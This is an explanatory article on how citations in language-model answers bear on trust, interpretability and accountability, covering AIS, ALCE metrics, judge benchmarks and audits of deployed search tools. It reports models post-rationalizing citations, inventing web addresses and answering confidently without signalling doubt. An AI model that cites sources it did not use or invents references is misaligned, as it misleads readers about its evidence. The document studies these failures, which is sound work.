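# Trustworthy, interpretable and accountable question answering by language models: what counts as evidence for each property

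## What do trustworthy, interpretable and accountable mean for an answer?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which word or fragment of a word is likely to come next. It learns to do this from an enormous body of writing, most of it from the web. Many people now use these models to look things up, typing a question in ordinary language and getting back anything from one sentence to a long report. The answer often includes citations, which are markers that link a claim to an identified source. A claim is a single factual statement in the answer that can be checked.

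Researchers expect a lot from those markers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution*, expect work on them to make models "more trustworthy and easier to understand", and Huang and Chang (2023), in *Citation*, present them in their subtitle as a key to "responsible and accountable" models. Trustworthiness is about whether a reader should rely on the answer, and interpretability is about whether anyone can tell how the system arrived at it. Accountability is about the consequences that people and organisations can face when the answer is wrong. An answer can have one of these properties and lack the others. How a citation bears on each property depends a good deal on what kind of system wrote the answer and when the citation was added.

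### Three kinds of system

A model with no documents in its input answers from parametric memory, which is the information training has left in its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Asked for the capital of Germany, it answers "Berlin" without looking anything up. Huang and Chang explain that such an answer is hard to trace to a source because training turns text into numerical representations with no clear mapping to individual documents, whereas a search engine keeps an index that leads back to the page. A single output also usually draws on many documents. The model will still give a reference on request, but it generates the reference from the same memory as the answer, and the cited work may not exist.

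Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches documents and places them in the model's input before the model answers. For example, the pipeline in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) cuts Wikipedia into short chunks, picks thirty by matching words in the question, reorders them with a more careful ranking model, and gives the best five to the language model along with the question. Retrieval does not change the model's weights, so the answer could come from the documents or from what the model learned in training, and the text does not show which.

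A deep research agent searches in many steps and then writes a long report with citations. Li and colleagues describe an early related system, WebGPT (2021), whose developers trained a model to search and navigate the web and collect references as it browsed. Current agents have more autonomy. *No One to Blame* (2026) contrasts older AI systems, which work as passive tools on strictly defined tasks, with agentic ones that pursue open-ended goals over long periods with little human intervention. A deep research agent therefore makes many intermediate choices, such as which queries to run and which pages to drop, and a reader who has only the report sees almost none of them.

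### When the citation enters

Wallat and colleagues classify citing systems by when they connect sources to the sentences in an answer. In the simplest design, the model answers from memory, and a separate search then looks for documents that support the answer. In the second, the model has retrieved documents in its input but writes its answer without citations, and a second, independent search then adds the sources. In the third, the model inserts the citations itself as it writes an answer from the documents in its input.

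On their view, both designs that add citations afterwards are necessarily unfaithful, because a citation added to an existing answer cannot show how that answer arose. That seems right for sentences the later step leaves unchanged, but it is less clear for systems that also revise the answer. RARR, which Li and colleagues describe, finds evidence for a finished text and edits whatever the evidence does not support. If it replaces a wrong date with the date on the retrieved page, that page did shape the final wording.

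When a model cites while writing, its citations can reflect how it produced the answer, but they may not. Even Command R+, the Cohere model in the Wikipedia pipeline, predicts which documents are relevant, then which ones to cite, and then drafts an answer without citations before writing the cited version.

### The Berlin example

Wallat and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an example in which someone asks a RAG system for the capital of Germany. Document 1 states that the capital is Berlin, while document 2 mentions only that Berlin has the best night-life. The system answers "Berlin" and cites document 1.

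The model may have taken the answer from document 1, or it may have produced "Berlin" from parametric memory, as it would have done with no documents, and then cited a passage that matched. The second route is called post-rationalization. The answer and the citation are correct either way, and the outputs are identical, so a reader cannot tell from them which route the model took.

Citing Document 2, the night-life page, would not support the claim, because the page does not state it. If the system cites the page because the word "Berlin" occurs in it, the citation is also post-rationalized. If the page instead influenced the model to answer "Berlin", the citation correctly shows what affected the answer, but it is still not evidence that the answer is true.

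Support and influence therefore vary independently, and Wallat and colleagues require both. Their definition of a faithful citation has three conditions: the document is among those the system retrieved, it supports the statement, and it had a causal effect on the statement. (Readers of this literature should know that some authors use "faithfulness" for support alone.) Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, separate the same two relations under other names. A corroborative source backs the output up, and a contributive source, in their usage mainly a training document, influenced the model to produce it. They put both into a single formula:

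A = {(z, s) : z ∈ Z, s ∈ D, v(z, s) ≥ α}

Here z is a stretch of the answer that needs a source, Z is the set of all such stretches, s is a candidate source from a collection D, v is a function that scores how well the source fits, and α is the minimum score for a pair to count. The choice of v matters most. For corroboration, v can measure whether the text of s implies the text of z, which anyone with both texts can check. For contribution, v must be counterfactual and involve the model, so checking it requires access to the system or at least the ability to rerun it.

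Whether the system really used document 1 hardly matters for the Berlin question, because a reader can easily check the answer there. It matters more when checking is hard, as with the legal and medical questions Wallat and colleagues have in mind, where the documents are difficult and a superficial match can pass for a real one. Suppose someone replaced document 1 with an old page naming Bonn, the former West German capital. A system that had really been using the document would have to change its answer, or rely on another source and stop citing this one. A post-rationalizing system could keep answering "Berlin" and might keep citing the page. Its answer would still be correct, so whether an answer is true is a separate question from whether the system used the source it cites.

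### Trustworthy

Trust is an attitude of the reader, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the system. *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) describes trust as a belief that the information is credible and factually correct, and notes that misleading cues in an interface can produce misplaced trust. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2020) defines trustworthiness relative to a contract, meaning a particular behaviour that the user expects. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping it.

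Under this definition, whether an answer is trustworthy depends largely on the contract, so the claim can't be tested until the contract is named. For question answering, the contract might require that every claim be true, or only that the cited document support every claim, or that the system decline to answer when there is too little evidence. A system that accurately reports a mistaken page would meet the requirement for support but not the one for truth. The contract should also specify the context, since a model can be dependable on common questions and poor on rare ones.

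Jacovi and Miller imagine two classifiers that are each right half the time on yes-or-no questions. One guesses at random, while the other errs in a pattern that an explanation reveals, so a user can tell on which inputs to believe it. Only the second classifier is useful. On this account, readers need a way to tell right answers from wrong ones before they can trust a model's correctness, and high average accuracy doesn't give them one.

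Trust is warranted when trustworthiness causes it. The test is to measure how much people trust the system, change how well it performs (by crippling it, say, or replacing it with an oracle), and measure their trust again. If their trust does not change, something other than trustworthiness caused it, such as an attractive interface. Good models often have attractive interfaces because both cost money, but the interface does not make the model good. People can therefore place unwarranted trust in a system that is trustworthy, in which case they avoid harm only by luck.

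Jacovi and Miller distinguish two sources of trust. Intrinsic trust comes from seeing how the system reasons and finding that it matches one's idea of good reasoning, as when a doctor cites respectable studies. Extrinsic trust comes from a record of good behaviour under a sound evaluation, such as the doctor's history of correct diagnoses. Citations can warrant intrinsic trust only if they help the user grasp the system's *true* reasoning process, and a post-rationalized citation shows a process that did not take place. Where nobody has established that citations are faithful, the warrant for trust has to be extrinsic, based on measurements on questions that resemble the ones readers will ask.

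Trust also requires that the user have something to lose. Asking people in an experiment whether they trust a system on a question they could answer themselves, such as the Berlin question, therefore measures neither trust nor trustworthiness.

### Interpretable

An answer is interpretable if there is a faithful account of how it arose, meaning one that accurately represents the process that produced it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the account is to people. The account might be a written-out chain of reasoning, a heat map that colours the input words by importance, or the citations that a model prints with its answer, which Wallat and colleagues call a special kind of self-explanation.

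Plausibility is easy to measure by asking people. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people cannot measure faithfulness, because judges who understood the model well enough to grade its explanation would not need the explanation. Comparing the explanation with one that a human wrote for the correct answer does not help either, because a faithful explanation of a wrong answer should look wrong.

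An explanation can be useful without accurately describing what the model did. Suppose a heat map highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users learn to accept the answers with sensible-looking maps, and their decisions improve, even though every map misrepresents what the model did. A citation display could likewise help readers pick out good answers while misreporting where the answers came from. That would be worth having, but it would be evidence about reliance, not interpretability.

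When researchers call a model "inherently interpretable" because of its design, Jacovi and Goldberg treat that as a claim that needs verifying like any other. The same caution applies to the claim that a RAG system answers "from" its documents. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against demanding perfect faithfulness, because any explanation simplifies and so will misdescribe the model on some inputs. They prefer to judge faithfulness by degree, for particular tasks or regions of input. By that standard, it takes a high rate of post-rationalized citations on the kind of question at hand, not just one, to show that a system's citations are worthless as explanations. Measuring that rate requires tests of causal use, which change the source and check whether the answer changes.

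### Accountable

"Accountable" has a loose sense and a strict one. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens (2010) distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a positive quality people ascribe to officials or organisations, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement under which somebody can hold an actor to account. Only the mechanism is something an observer can find present or absent.

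The strict definition of accountability comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), an earlier article about the institutions of the European Union. Under this definition, an actor is accountable to a forum if it must explain what it did and defend it, if the forum can question the actor and judge its behaviour, and if the actor could suffer consequences as a result. An actor can be a person or an organisation. Forums include courts, auditors, parliaments and journalists, and consequences range from fines to loss of reputation. Consequences must be possible, even if they never occur, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information.

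Bovens says explicitly that transparency falls short of accountability, because publishing something does not oblige any particular body to examine it. A company could release both Berlin documents and a complete log of the model's computation and still not have to explain itself to anyone. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) likewise reports the view that explainability is necessary for accountability but not sufficient. The citations that Huang and Chang call "anchors for accountability" could therefore help a forum hold an actor to account, but they are not enough on their own. Huang and Chang themselves caution that citations may imply a responsibility that a model, as an artificial entity, is not equipped to bear.

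*Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) assigns the role of actor to natural persons, groups or organisations, such as the developers, deployers, manufacturers or users of a system, who answer to a court, a supervisor or an auditor. A chatbot will readily reply when someone asks why it answered "Berlin", but it does not fit this role because it is under no obligation and has nothing to lose. *Follow the Norm* (2026) observes that AI systems are not persons with moral standing, but that users increasingly treat them as accountable persons, encouraged by human-like design.

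It can be hard to tell which of the parties behind an answer should be held to account, a difficulty Bovens calls the problem of many hands. A wrong answer may involve the author of a web page, the operator of a search index, the company that trained the model and the company that built the product. His simplest remedy is to hold the organisation as a whole to account, so that the forum doesn't have to work out who inside it did what. That works less well when a product combines parts from several companies, because the forum must still work out which company is responsible. Who has a legal duty to give an account, and what records they must keep, are separate questions from the definition of accountability.

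The table lists what would count for and against each property. The observations have little in common, and a citation that supports its claim would not be enough to fill any cell in the middle column.

| Property | Observation that would support it | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy: reliance is warranted | On questions like the reader's, the system keeps a stated contract at a known rate, and people rely on it less when someone makes it worse | The system breaks the contract more often than its users have reason to expect, or their reliance stays put when someone makes it worse |
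| Interpretable: the account of how the answer arose is faithful | Changing the source that the account names changes the answer, or the citation, as the account implies | Document 1 no longer names Berlin, and the system still answers "Berlin" and still cites document 1, in case after case |
| Accountable: an identifiable actor must answer for it | A named person or organisation has to explain the answer to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences | Nobody has to explain, or the body that hears the explanation can do nothing about it |

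## How is it tested whether a cited source supports a claim?

A person can test whether a source supports a claim by reading both. To get consistent results, testers have to agree on what the sentence claims, how much a reader may infer from the source, and what to do when the source supports only part of the claim. Because human raters are slow and expensive, testers have also tried using software to make these judgments. When they do, the software's reliability limits how much readers can conclude from a published citation score.

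### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines a property called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), and the later benchmarks build on this definition. Roughly, a sentence s has the property if a reader would agree with the statement "According to P, s", where P is the part of the source collection that the system cites.

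This test needs a sentence with a definite meaning. The definition therefore starts from the standalone proposition, a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret once they know the time at which it applies. One of the paper's examples is "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". "He was 25 years old" is not a standalone proposition, because nothing identifies "he". "George Harrison was 25 years old" also fails, because it doesn't specify when he was that age. "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" passes, because the definition pairs every sentence with a time, and the 15 years are counted back from it.

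Real answers are full of sentences like "He was 25 years old", especially in conversation. For these the definition substitutes an explicature, a term from linguistics for a paraphrase that keeps the meaning a sentence has in its context but can be read without that context. If a user has just asked how old Harrison was when *Wonderwall Music* came out, even the fragment "25 years old" has the full sentence about the album as its explicature. The complete definition has four conditions:

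- the system provides P along with the sentence;
- the sentence is interpretable in its context;
- its explicature is a standalone proposition;
- a generic hearer would, at a chosen level of confidence, affirm "According to P" followed by the explicature.

The generic hearer is an idealisation, since real readers bring different knowledge and assumptions to a text. If a passage gives Harrison's birth date (25 February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968), it supports the claim about his age only for a reader who does the subtraction. Similarly, a reader given the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes must add them up, and already know that those films are the trilogy, to find support for "*The Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes". Rashkin and colleagues list both as hard cases. They instruct annotators to be strict and assume nothing beyond the text,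 but annotators still have some room to judge what counts as an assumption.

The definition covers only whether a source supports a claim. It deliberately excludes whether the claim is true, so source quality needs a separate measure. It also doesn't cover whether the system used the source.

Human annotation takes two stages. Annotators first see the answer and any preceding conversation, without the source, and decide whether they can interpret everything in the answer. If they can, they then see the source and decide whether it fully supports all the information in the answer. Hiding the source at first matters because readers who can see it tend to repair vague sentences without noticing. In the second stage, a misleading phrase, missing context or a slightly altered detail is enough to fail the whole answer. Five annotators from a trained team of nine judged each answer, and the majority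 decided.

One result suggests that the procedure measures what it should. On 200 questions from QReCC, a set of question-and-answer conversations, annotators judged 87 to 88 per cent of the interpretable answers attributable when the model had the document in its input, but only 22 to 25 per cent when it didn't. A low score does not always mean a bad answer. On Wizard of Wikipedia, a set of more casual conversations, the human-written reference replies scored 15.6 per cent, lower than every model tested, presumably because people chatting about a topic add things that the document doesn't contain.

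Annotators agreed with each other fairly well about support on QReCC, scoring 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Their agreement with two of the paper's authors, who judged 50 of the examples and discussed them until they reached a consensus, was only 0.54, and the authors were stricter. A typical dispute concerned a page on which "Mayer" sets up a charity and an answer that credits "John Mayer". Accepting and rejecting that answer as supported are both defensible, so the human judgments used to test software already reflect a choice about how lenient to be, and that choice affects the software's results.

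### Replacing the raters with an entailment model

*Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022) applies the definition to a simple case. The system receives a question that someone typed into Google and returns a short answer with a pointer to one Wikipedia paragraph. Human raters answer the two AIS questions about each answer and its paragraph. The system's score is the share of 1,000 questions for which most raters judge the answer attributable to the paragraph.

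Besides the human ratings, they computed AutoAIS, a metric introduced by the developers of RARR, a system that edits finished answers to fit retrieved evidence. AutoAIS replaces the raters with an entailment model, a classifier that decides whether one text implies another. The classifier takes the cited paragraph, the question and the answer as input and outputs a probability that the paragraph implies the answer. A probability of 0.5 or more counts as support.

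AutoAIS and human raters give similar scores when averaged over a whole system. The best system that retrieved documents before answering got 66.3 from AutoAIS and 65.5 from the raters, while the best one that answered first and searched afterwards got 53.9 and 55.6. Across all the systems, the correlation between AutoAIS and human ratings was 0.96. Exact match, the older method of comparing an answer with a stored correct one, correlated with the human ratings at only 0.45. Bohnet and colleagues found that the correlation between AutoAIS and human ratings was much lower on individual questions and varied from system to system, and they advise against reading much into individual scores.

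A classifier can be accurate on average and still unreliable on individual citations, because its errors can cancel out. Suppose the raters find 66 of a system's 100 answers supported, and the classifier wrongly rejects ten of those and wrongly accepts ten others. It will also report 66, although a fifth of its verdicts are wrong. A correlation across systems can hide even errors that don't cancel, since a classifier that scored every system too low by the same amount would still correlate perfectly with the raters. AutoAIS did score some systems too low. It gave 41.9 to a system that answered from a large model's memory and found its paragraph by matching keywords, while the raters gave that system 48.6. The correlation of 0.96 is therefore a good reason to use AutoAIS to rank systems during development, but a poor reason to trust its verdict on a particular citation, which is usually what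 a reader wants.

The agreement between AutoAIS and human ratings also weakens when a system uses AutoAIS to choose its citations. In one experiment, the system cited whichever of fifty retrieved paragraphs had the highest AutoAIS score. Human ratings rose from 65.5 to 71.4 for the best retrieve-first system, but this was a smaller rise than the usual relation between the two measures would predict, because picking the top scorer out of fifty favours paragraphs that the classifier overrates. The paper therefore reports only human ratings for these versions. Anyone who trains or filters a system with an automatic scorer should also rely on human ratings, or at least evaluate the system with a different scorer.

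### Citation recall and citation precision

AutoAIS checks one answer against one source, but longer answers make many claims, some with several citations. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark for these longer answers, called ALCE. It has 1,000 questions from each of three datasets: ASQA, which contains ambiguous factual questions; QAMPARI, whose answers are lists; and ELI5, which contains "explain like I'm five" questions from Reddit. The system being tested retrieves 100-word passages and may cite up to three of them for each statement.

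Write φ(premise, hypothesis) for the output of the entailment model, which is 1 if the premise implies the hypothesis and 0 if it doesn't. Let s be a statement and C the set of passages cited for it. Then:

recall(s) = 1 if C is not empty and φ(all passages in C joined together, s) = 1; otherwise 0

The citation recall of an answer is the average over its statements. Precision belongs to individual citations. A citation c is "irrelevant" if both of these conditions hold:

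(a) φ(c, s) = 0, so c is not enough by itself

(b) φ(the passages in C without c, s) = 1, so the others are enough without it

A citation scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant, and it scores 0 otherwise. Citation precision is the average score over all citations in the answer.

The following invented answer makes four claims with six citations.

| Claim | Passages cited | Recall of the claim | Score of each citation |
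|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin is the capital of Germany | Passage 1 states this | 1 | 1 |
| Berlin has more inhabitants than Hamburg | Passage 2 gives Berlin's population, passage 3 gives Hamburg's | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Berlin lies on the river Spree | Passage 4 covers only the city's night-life | 0 | 0 |
| Bonn was the capital of West Germany | Passage 5 states this, passage 6 is about Beethoven's childhood | 1 | 1 and 0 |

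Three of the four claims are supported, so recall is 3/4. For precision, passage 1 scores 1 because it is sufficient alone. Passages 2 and 3 support their claim only together, so condition (b) fails for both and each scores 1. Passage 4 scores 0 because its claim is not supported. Passage 5 scores 1 because it is sufficient alone. Passage 6 is not sufficient, and passage 5 supports the claim without it, so both conditions hold and passage 6 scores 0. Four of the six citations score 1, so precision is 4/6. Some papers, including *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024), combine recall and precision into a citation F1, which is their harmonic mean. Here it is 12/17, or about 0.71.

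The claim about the Spree is true, but it scores 0 because the formulas use only the claim and the passages cited for it.

A sentence with no citation lowers recall but doesn't affect precision, so a system that cites only its safest sentence can reach perfect precision. Two passages that each prove the same claim both score 1, as Gao and colleagues intended, because careful human writers often cite more than one source. But suppose the answer above cited a seventh passage for the Hamburg claim, one that also gives Berlin's population. Passage 2 would become "irrelevant", because it can't support the claim alone and the other citations support the claim without it. The new passage would be irrelevant for the same reason. Both would score 0, although the claim needs one of them, and adding a good citation would lower the answer's precision from 4/6 to 3/7. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that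 the rule wrongly penalises a citation that supports part of a claim when other citations cover that part too.

High citation scores are also easy to get by copying. On ASQA, answers that consisted of the top retrieved passage, cited to itself, scored 99.4 per cent for both recall and precision. Copying only the passage's first two sentences scored 98.7 per cent, but those answers contained only 18.9 per cent of the facts a correct answer needed, against 40.4 per cent for ChatGPT with five passages in its input. ALCE therefore reports correctness and fluency alongside the citation scores. On ELI5, ChatGPT's answers were more correct but much less well cited when it worked from memory. They covered 18.6 per cent of the reference answers, against 12.0 per cent with passages, but citations added to them afterwards had a recall of only 15.5 per cent, against 51.1 per cent.

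### Choices that move the score

ALCE treats each sentence as one claim (and, for list questions, each item on the list), which is convenient but arbitrary. *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the question is who plays Patrick in the film *10 Things I Hate About You*. The answer says Heath Ledger does, but the cited passage lists him among the stars without naming his role. As a single sentence, the claim fails and scores 0. Split into "Heath Ledger is in the film" and "Ledger plays Patrick", it scores 1/2, even though the supported half doesn't answer the question.

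Scoring citations by the sentence also goes wrong when they appear mid-sentence. *ALiiCE* (2024), a benchmark for such citations, describes a sentence with two claims in which one cited passage supports both and another supports only the second. ALCE's rule marks the narrower passage as redundant, though a careful author could reasonably cite it for that claim.

Splitting more finely fixes both of these problems but has drawbacks. It requires an extra step, usually done by another language model, and each fragment has to be rewritten so that it makes sense alone. Even a whole sentence can be unclear without its context. ALCE gives the entailment model only the passages and the sentence itself, so if the sentence opens with "It", the model isn't given the text that "it" refers to. Fine splitting can also miss errors that appear only when the parts are combined. Rashkin and colleagues had annotators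 judge summaries as a whole because two parts may each be faithful to an article but tell a different story when put together in the wrong order.

An all-or-nothing rule gives no credit for partial support, so a sentence with one wrong figure scores 0, the same as a sentence with no basis in the source. That may be the right policy for a drug dose, where one wrong figure can cause harm, but it loses information when the purpose is to compare two systems. ALCE has no grade for partial support because no model available in 2023 could reliably distinguish it from no support. Gao and colleagues tried prompting ChatGPT to do so, with poor results.

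The length of the source also affects the test. ALCE uses 100-word passages, partly because people can check them quickly, whereas commercial products of the time, such as Bing Chat, cited entire web pages. A longer source is more likely to contain a sentence that supports the claim, so the same answer should tend to score higher against pages than against passages. But the reader or entailment model then has to find that sentence, and the model can process only a limited amount of text. In another case from *ALiiCE*, the joined passages exceeded that limit, which can cut off evidence and produce a wrong verdict. Switching from passages to pages could therefore raise or lower an automatic score for reasons unrelated to citation quality.

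Some claims only repeat information from the question. In the data of Hu and colleagues, one answer to the question of who plays Fruma Sarah in *Fiddler on the Roof* starts by saying that she is a character in that musical. If counted as a separate claim, this easily earns credit, since almost any passage on the topic will support it. Adding "Germany has a capital city", with a suitable citation, to the Berlin answer would raise its recall from 3/4 to 4/5 and its precision from 4/6 to 5/7 without telling the reader anything new. ALCE's scoring requires a citation for every sentence, on the grounds that nearly all the sentences that models write contain useful information. Its formulas have no way to discount a claim that repeats the question, so a tester who wants to exclude one has to remove it before scoring. Two papers that both report "citation recall" can therefore have measured rather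 different things.

### Can automatic scorers be trusted?

The early evidence concerns entailment models and is now mostly of historical interest. In 2023 Gao and colleagues had people judge answers to 100 questions from each of ASQA and ELI5. For ChatGPT on ASQA, citation recall was 74.7 per cent when judged by the annotators and 75.3 per cent when measured with the entailment model. Despite these close averages, the model agreed with the annotators on only 85.1 per cent of individual sentences in the study, so about one in seven of its verdicts was wrong. Agreement on citation precision was 77.6 per cent, and the annotators accepted a third of the citations that the model flagged as irrelevant.

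The same study shows that using an automatic scorer to select answers can inflate their automatic scores. When ChatGPT wrote four answers and the experimenters kept the one with the best automatic recall, the automatic score on ASQA rose by 8.6 points and the human score by 4.6. On ELI5 the rises were 10.2 and 8.9, a much smaller gap.

Researchers have since turned to model judges, which are general language models prompted to grade citations or answers. Hu and colleagues built a benchmark called CAQA to test these judges. It has about 161,000 examples, and the way each example is made determines its correct label. The examples come from a knowledge graph, which is a database of three-part facts such as (Berlin, capital of, Germany), and from questions whose answers it contains. The facts that yield the answer count as full support. Deleting one of several required facts produces partial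 support, and replacing the answer with something else of the same type, such as another city, produces a contradiction. Similarly structured facts about unrelated things serve as irrelevant evidence. ChatGPT then turns each set of facts into a readable passage.

The examples also differ in how the evidence fits together. A single citation may be enough, or the answer may need independent facts from several citations (a union), facts that share an entity (an intersection), or a chain of facts (a concatenation). The claim "The director of *Metropolis* was born in Vienna" needs a chain if one page names the director as Fritz Lang and another gives Lang's birthplace.

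The study tested 25 automatic evaluators, two built specifically to judge citations and 23 language models. Without training on the benchmark, all of them had difficulty telling the different kinds of failed support apart, even when the prompt contained worked examples. Every evaluator was weak on partial support. The GPT models did worse on chains and intersections, and the open-source models did worse on unions. After training on CAQA, most of the language models scored above 90 per cent F1 on every category. Hu and colleagues also compared the evaluators with people and report that the generated labels are highly consistent with human annotation.

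The scores after training need some caution. Passages that ChatGPT writes from a few database facts are much tidier than web pages, and a model trained on thousands of them may learn patterns in how they were written as well as how to judge support. But the trained evaluators also beat the purpose-built ones on a dataset from outside the benchmark, so they learned more than those patterns. Still, the results without training are more useful to anyone reading a citation score, since general models used as judges usually haven't had this training. Such a judge is likely to be weakest on cases like the Heath Ledger one, where the source is on the right topic and names the right person but omits the fact needed to support the claim.

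Deep research agents make the judge's job harder because there is much more to check. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested how well judges notice errors in this material by planting them. They took reports and search records from strong agents and had a language model introduce one specific error at a chosen place, leaving the rest unchanged. Two annotators with graduate-level training checked that the edited version contained the intended error, that the original did not, and that the edit had introduced no other major error. This left 472 pairs of original and edited versions, of which 140 have an error in the agent's reasoning, 132 in its use of tools such as search, and 200 in the final report.

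Some of the errors are very small. In a report about investment methods, the editor swapped two citation numbers in neighbouring sentences, which only someone who knows what the two sources contain could notice. In a report about crop nutrition, "selenate" became "selenite", a different compound.

Fourteen judges, including leading models of May 2026, scored the original and the damaged version separately. A judge caught the error if it gave the original a strictly higher score. The best overall results were 45.7 per cent for reasoning (GPT-OSS-120B), 54.5 per cent for tool use and 47.5 per cent for reports (both GPT-5.3-Codex). The judges often failed to mark the damaged version down, but results near 50 per cent do not mean they did no better than tossing a coin, because a tie counts as a miss and a judge that gave every version the same mark would score zero.

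The table gives the share of planted errors caught, by type, using Wang and colleagues' categories. The row for unsupported claims in reports combines wrong citations with missing evidence and invented facts.

| Planted error | Pairs | Best judge | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search: wrong tool chosen | 11 | 90.9% | 90.9% | 81.8% |
| Search: claim credited to the wrong source, or found in no source | 54 | 51.9% | 37.0% | 51.9% |
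| Reasoning: evidence invented or left out | 71 | 38.0% | 33.8% | 21.1% |
| Report: wrong citation, missing evidence or invented fact | 83 | 51.8% | 33.7% | 37.3% |
| Report: incoherent argument | 29 | 65.5% | 48.3% | 48.3% |
| Report: off topic, or incomplete | 58 | 43.1% | 39.7% | 29.3% |

A wrong choice of tool is easy to spot, although eleven pairs are too few to conclude much. Even the best judge missed roughly half or more of the errors that concern sources, which are the errors a test of support is meant to find, and GPT-5.4 missed about two in three. A judge can tell from the text alone that an argument contradicts itself, but to find a misplaced citation it has to compare the text with the source.

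Part of the weakness comes from how the judges were asked to grade. Each judge read a whole report or search record and rated it from 1 to 5 on a few general qualities, and one wrong word may not change such a rating. When the judges graded one piece of a report at a time with the same kind of rating scheme, detection rose from 38.0 to 55.3 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 32.5 to 56.9 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When GPT-5.4 gave a single overall mark with no list of qualities to consider, grading smaller pieces raised detection only from 32.0 to 34.8 per cent. Some errors, such as a report drifting off topic, became harder to see in small pieces.

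A judge that compares a single claim with a single passage, as people do in the AIS procedure, has a narrower job than any of these and would probably do better, so the REFLECT figures shouldn't be applied to that setting. They are still a reason not to treat a judge's overall score for a report as evidence that its citations support its claims. They are also relevant to the common practice of having a system write several reports and a judge pick one. Judges were less accurate when they had to find the original among four to seven damaged versions than when they compared single pairs, and the drop was largest for search records. Developers who select reports this way need people to check a sample of the winners against the sources, because a report may have won because the judge missed an error in it.

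## How often do the citations of deployed systems hold up?

Auditors have applied these tests to answers from search engines, chatbots and deep research agents. They find four kinds of failure, which take different amounts of work to detect. A program can detect a dead link. A person can spot a page on the wrong subject at a glance. If the page is on the right subject but doesn't support the claim, someone has to read both closely to notice. To find claims with no citation, the auditor has to go through the answer claim by claim, because there are no links to follow.

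### The early audits

In February and March 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang put 1,450 queries to four search engines that answered in prose: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat (*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, 2023). The queries ranged from old Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford college's entrance exam. The researchers screened and coached 34 crowdworkers, who applied the "according to" test to each sentence in the answers and its cited pages.

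On average, the citations fully supported 51.5 per cent of sentences, and 74.5 per cent of citations supported their sentence. YouChat greatly lowered the average for sentences, because only 11.1 per cent of its sentences were fully supported. The other three systems scored between 58.7 and 68.7 per cent on this measure and averaged 65.0 per cent.

The raters nevertheless found the answers helpful, giving them 4.50 out of 5 on average. The engines with the most accurate citations got the lowest marks for helpfulness (a correlation of −0.96). Four engines are too few for that correlation to mean much, but Liu and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that copying, as on ALCE, raises citation scores without making answers more useful. When they asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat instead paraphrased two pages about biological evolution and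 cited both correctly.

Two years later, *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025) reported how the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight AI search tools on news. The Center took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave every tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60 per cent of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity got 37 per cent wrong and Grok 3 got 94 per cent.

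This was an easy lookup task, because the testers chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original within its first three results. The error rate is therefore weak evidence of how often a citation in an ordinary answer supports its claim. It better shows what the tools did when they couldn't find the source, as some publishers had blocked their crawlers. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles, signalled doubt in only 15 answers and never declined to answer.

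### Links that lead nowhere

In the Tow Center's test, 154 of Grok 3's 200 citations led to error pages. Grok 3 could have invented these links, or the pages could have existed and since disappeared. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tried to distinguish the two cases. Their program requested each address and, if the request failed, looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. They called a failed address stale if the archive had a copy and hallucinated if it had none.

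Rao and colleagues applied this to reports that ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had written for DeepResearch Bench, a benchmark of 100 research questions published in 2025. Depending on the system, between 5.4 and 18.5 per cent of the addresses failed, and between 3.0 and 13.3 per cent were hallucinated by this definition. They describe their rates as lower bounds. This is convincing for failed addresses, because they left out pages that refused access to a program. It is less convincing for hallucinated addresses, because a real page that the archive never saved also counts as hallucinated.

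Rao and colleagues also report that deep research agents hallucinate web addresses more often than models with a simple search tool (10.7 against 4.8 per cent). But they tested only two such agents, and nearly three-quarters of the pooled addresses came from Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, which had the highest rate of any system (13.3 per cent). OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5 per cent, lower than most of the simpler systems. The rate seems to depend on how the particular agent handles addresses. For GPT-4.1 and three other OpenAI models with search, every failed address lacked an archived copy, as one would expect if the models sometimes wrote addresses from memory instead of copying them from search results. Rao and colleagues couldn't confirm this from outside the systems.

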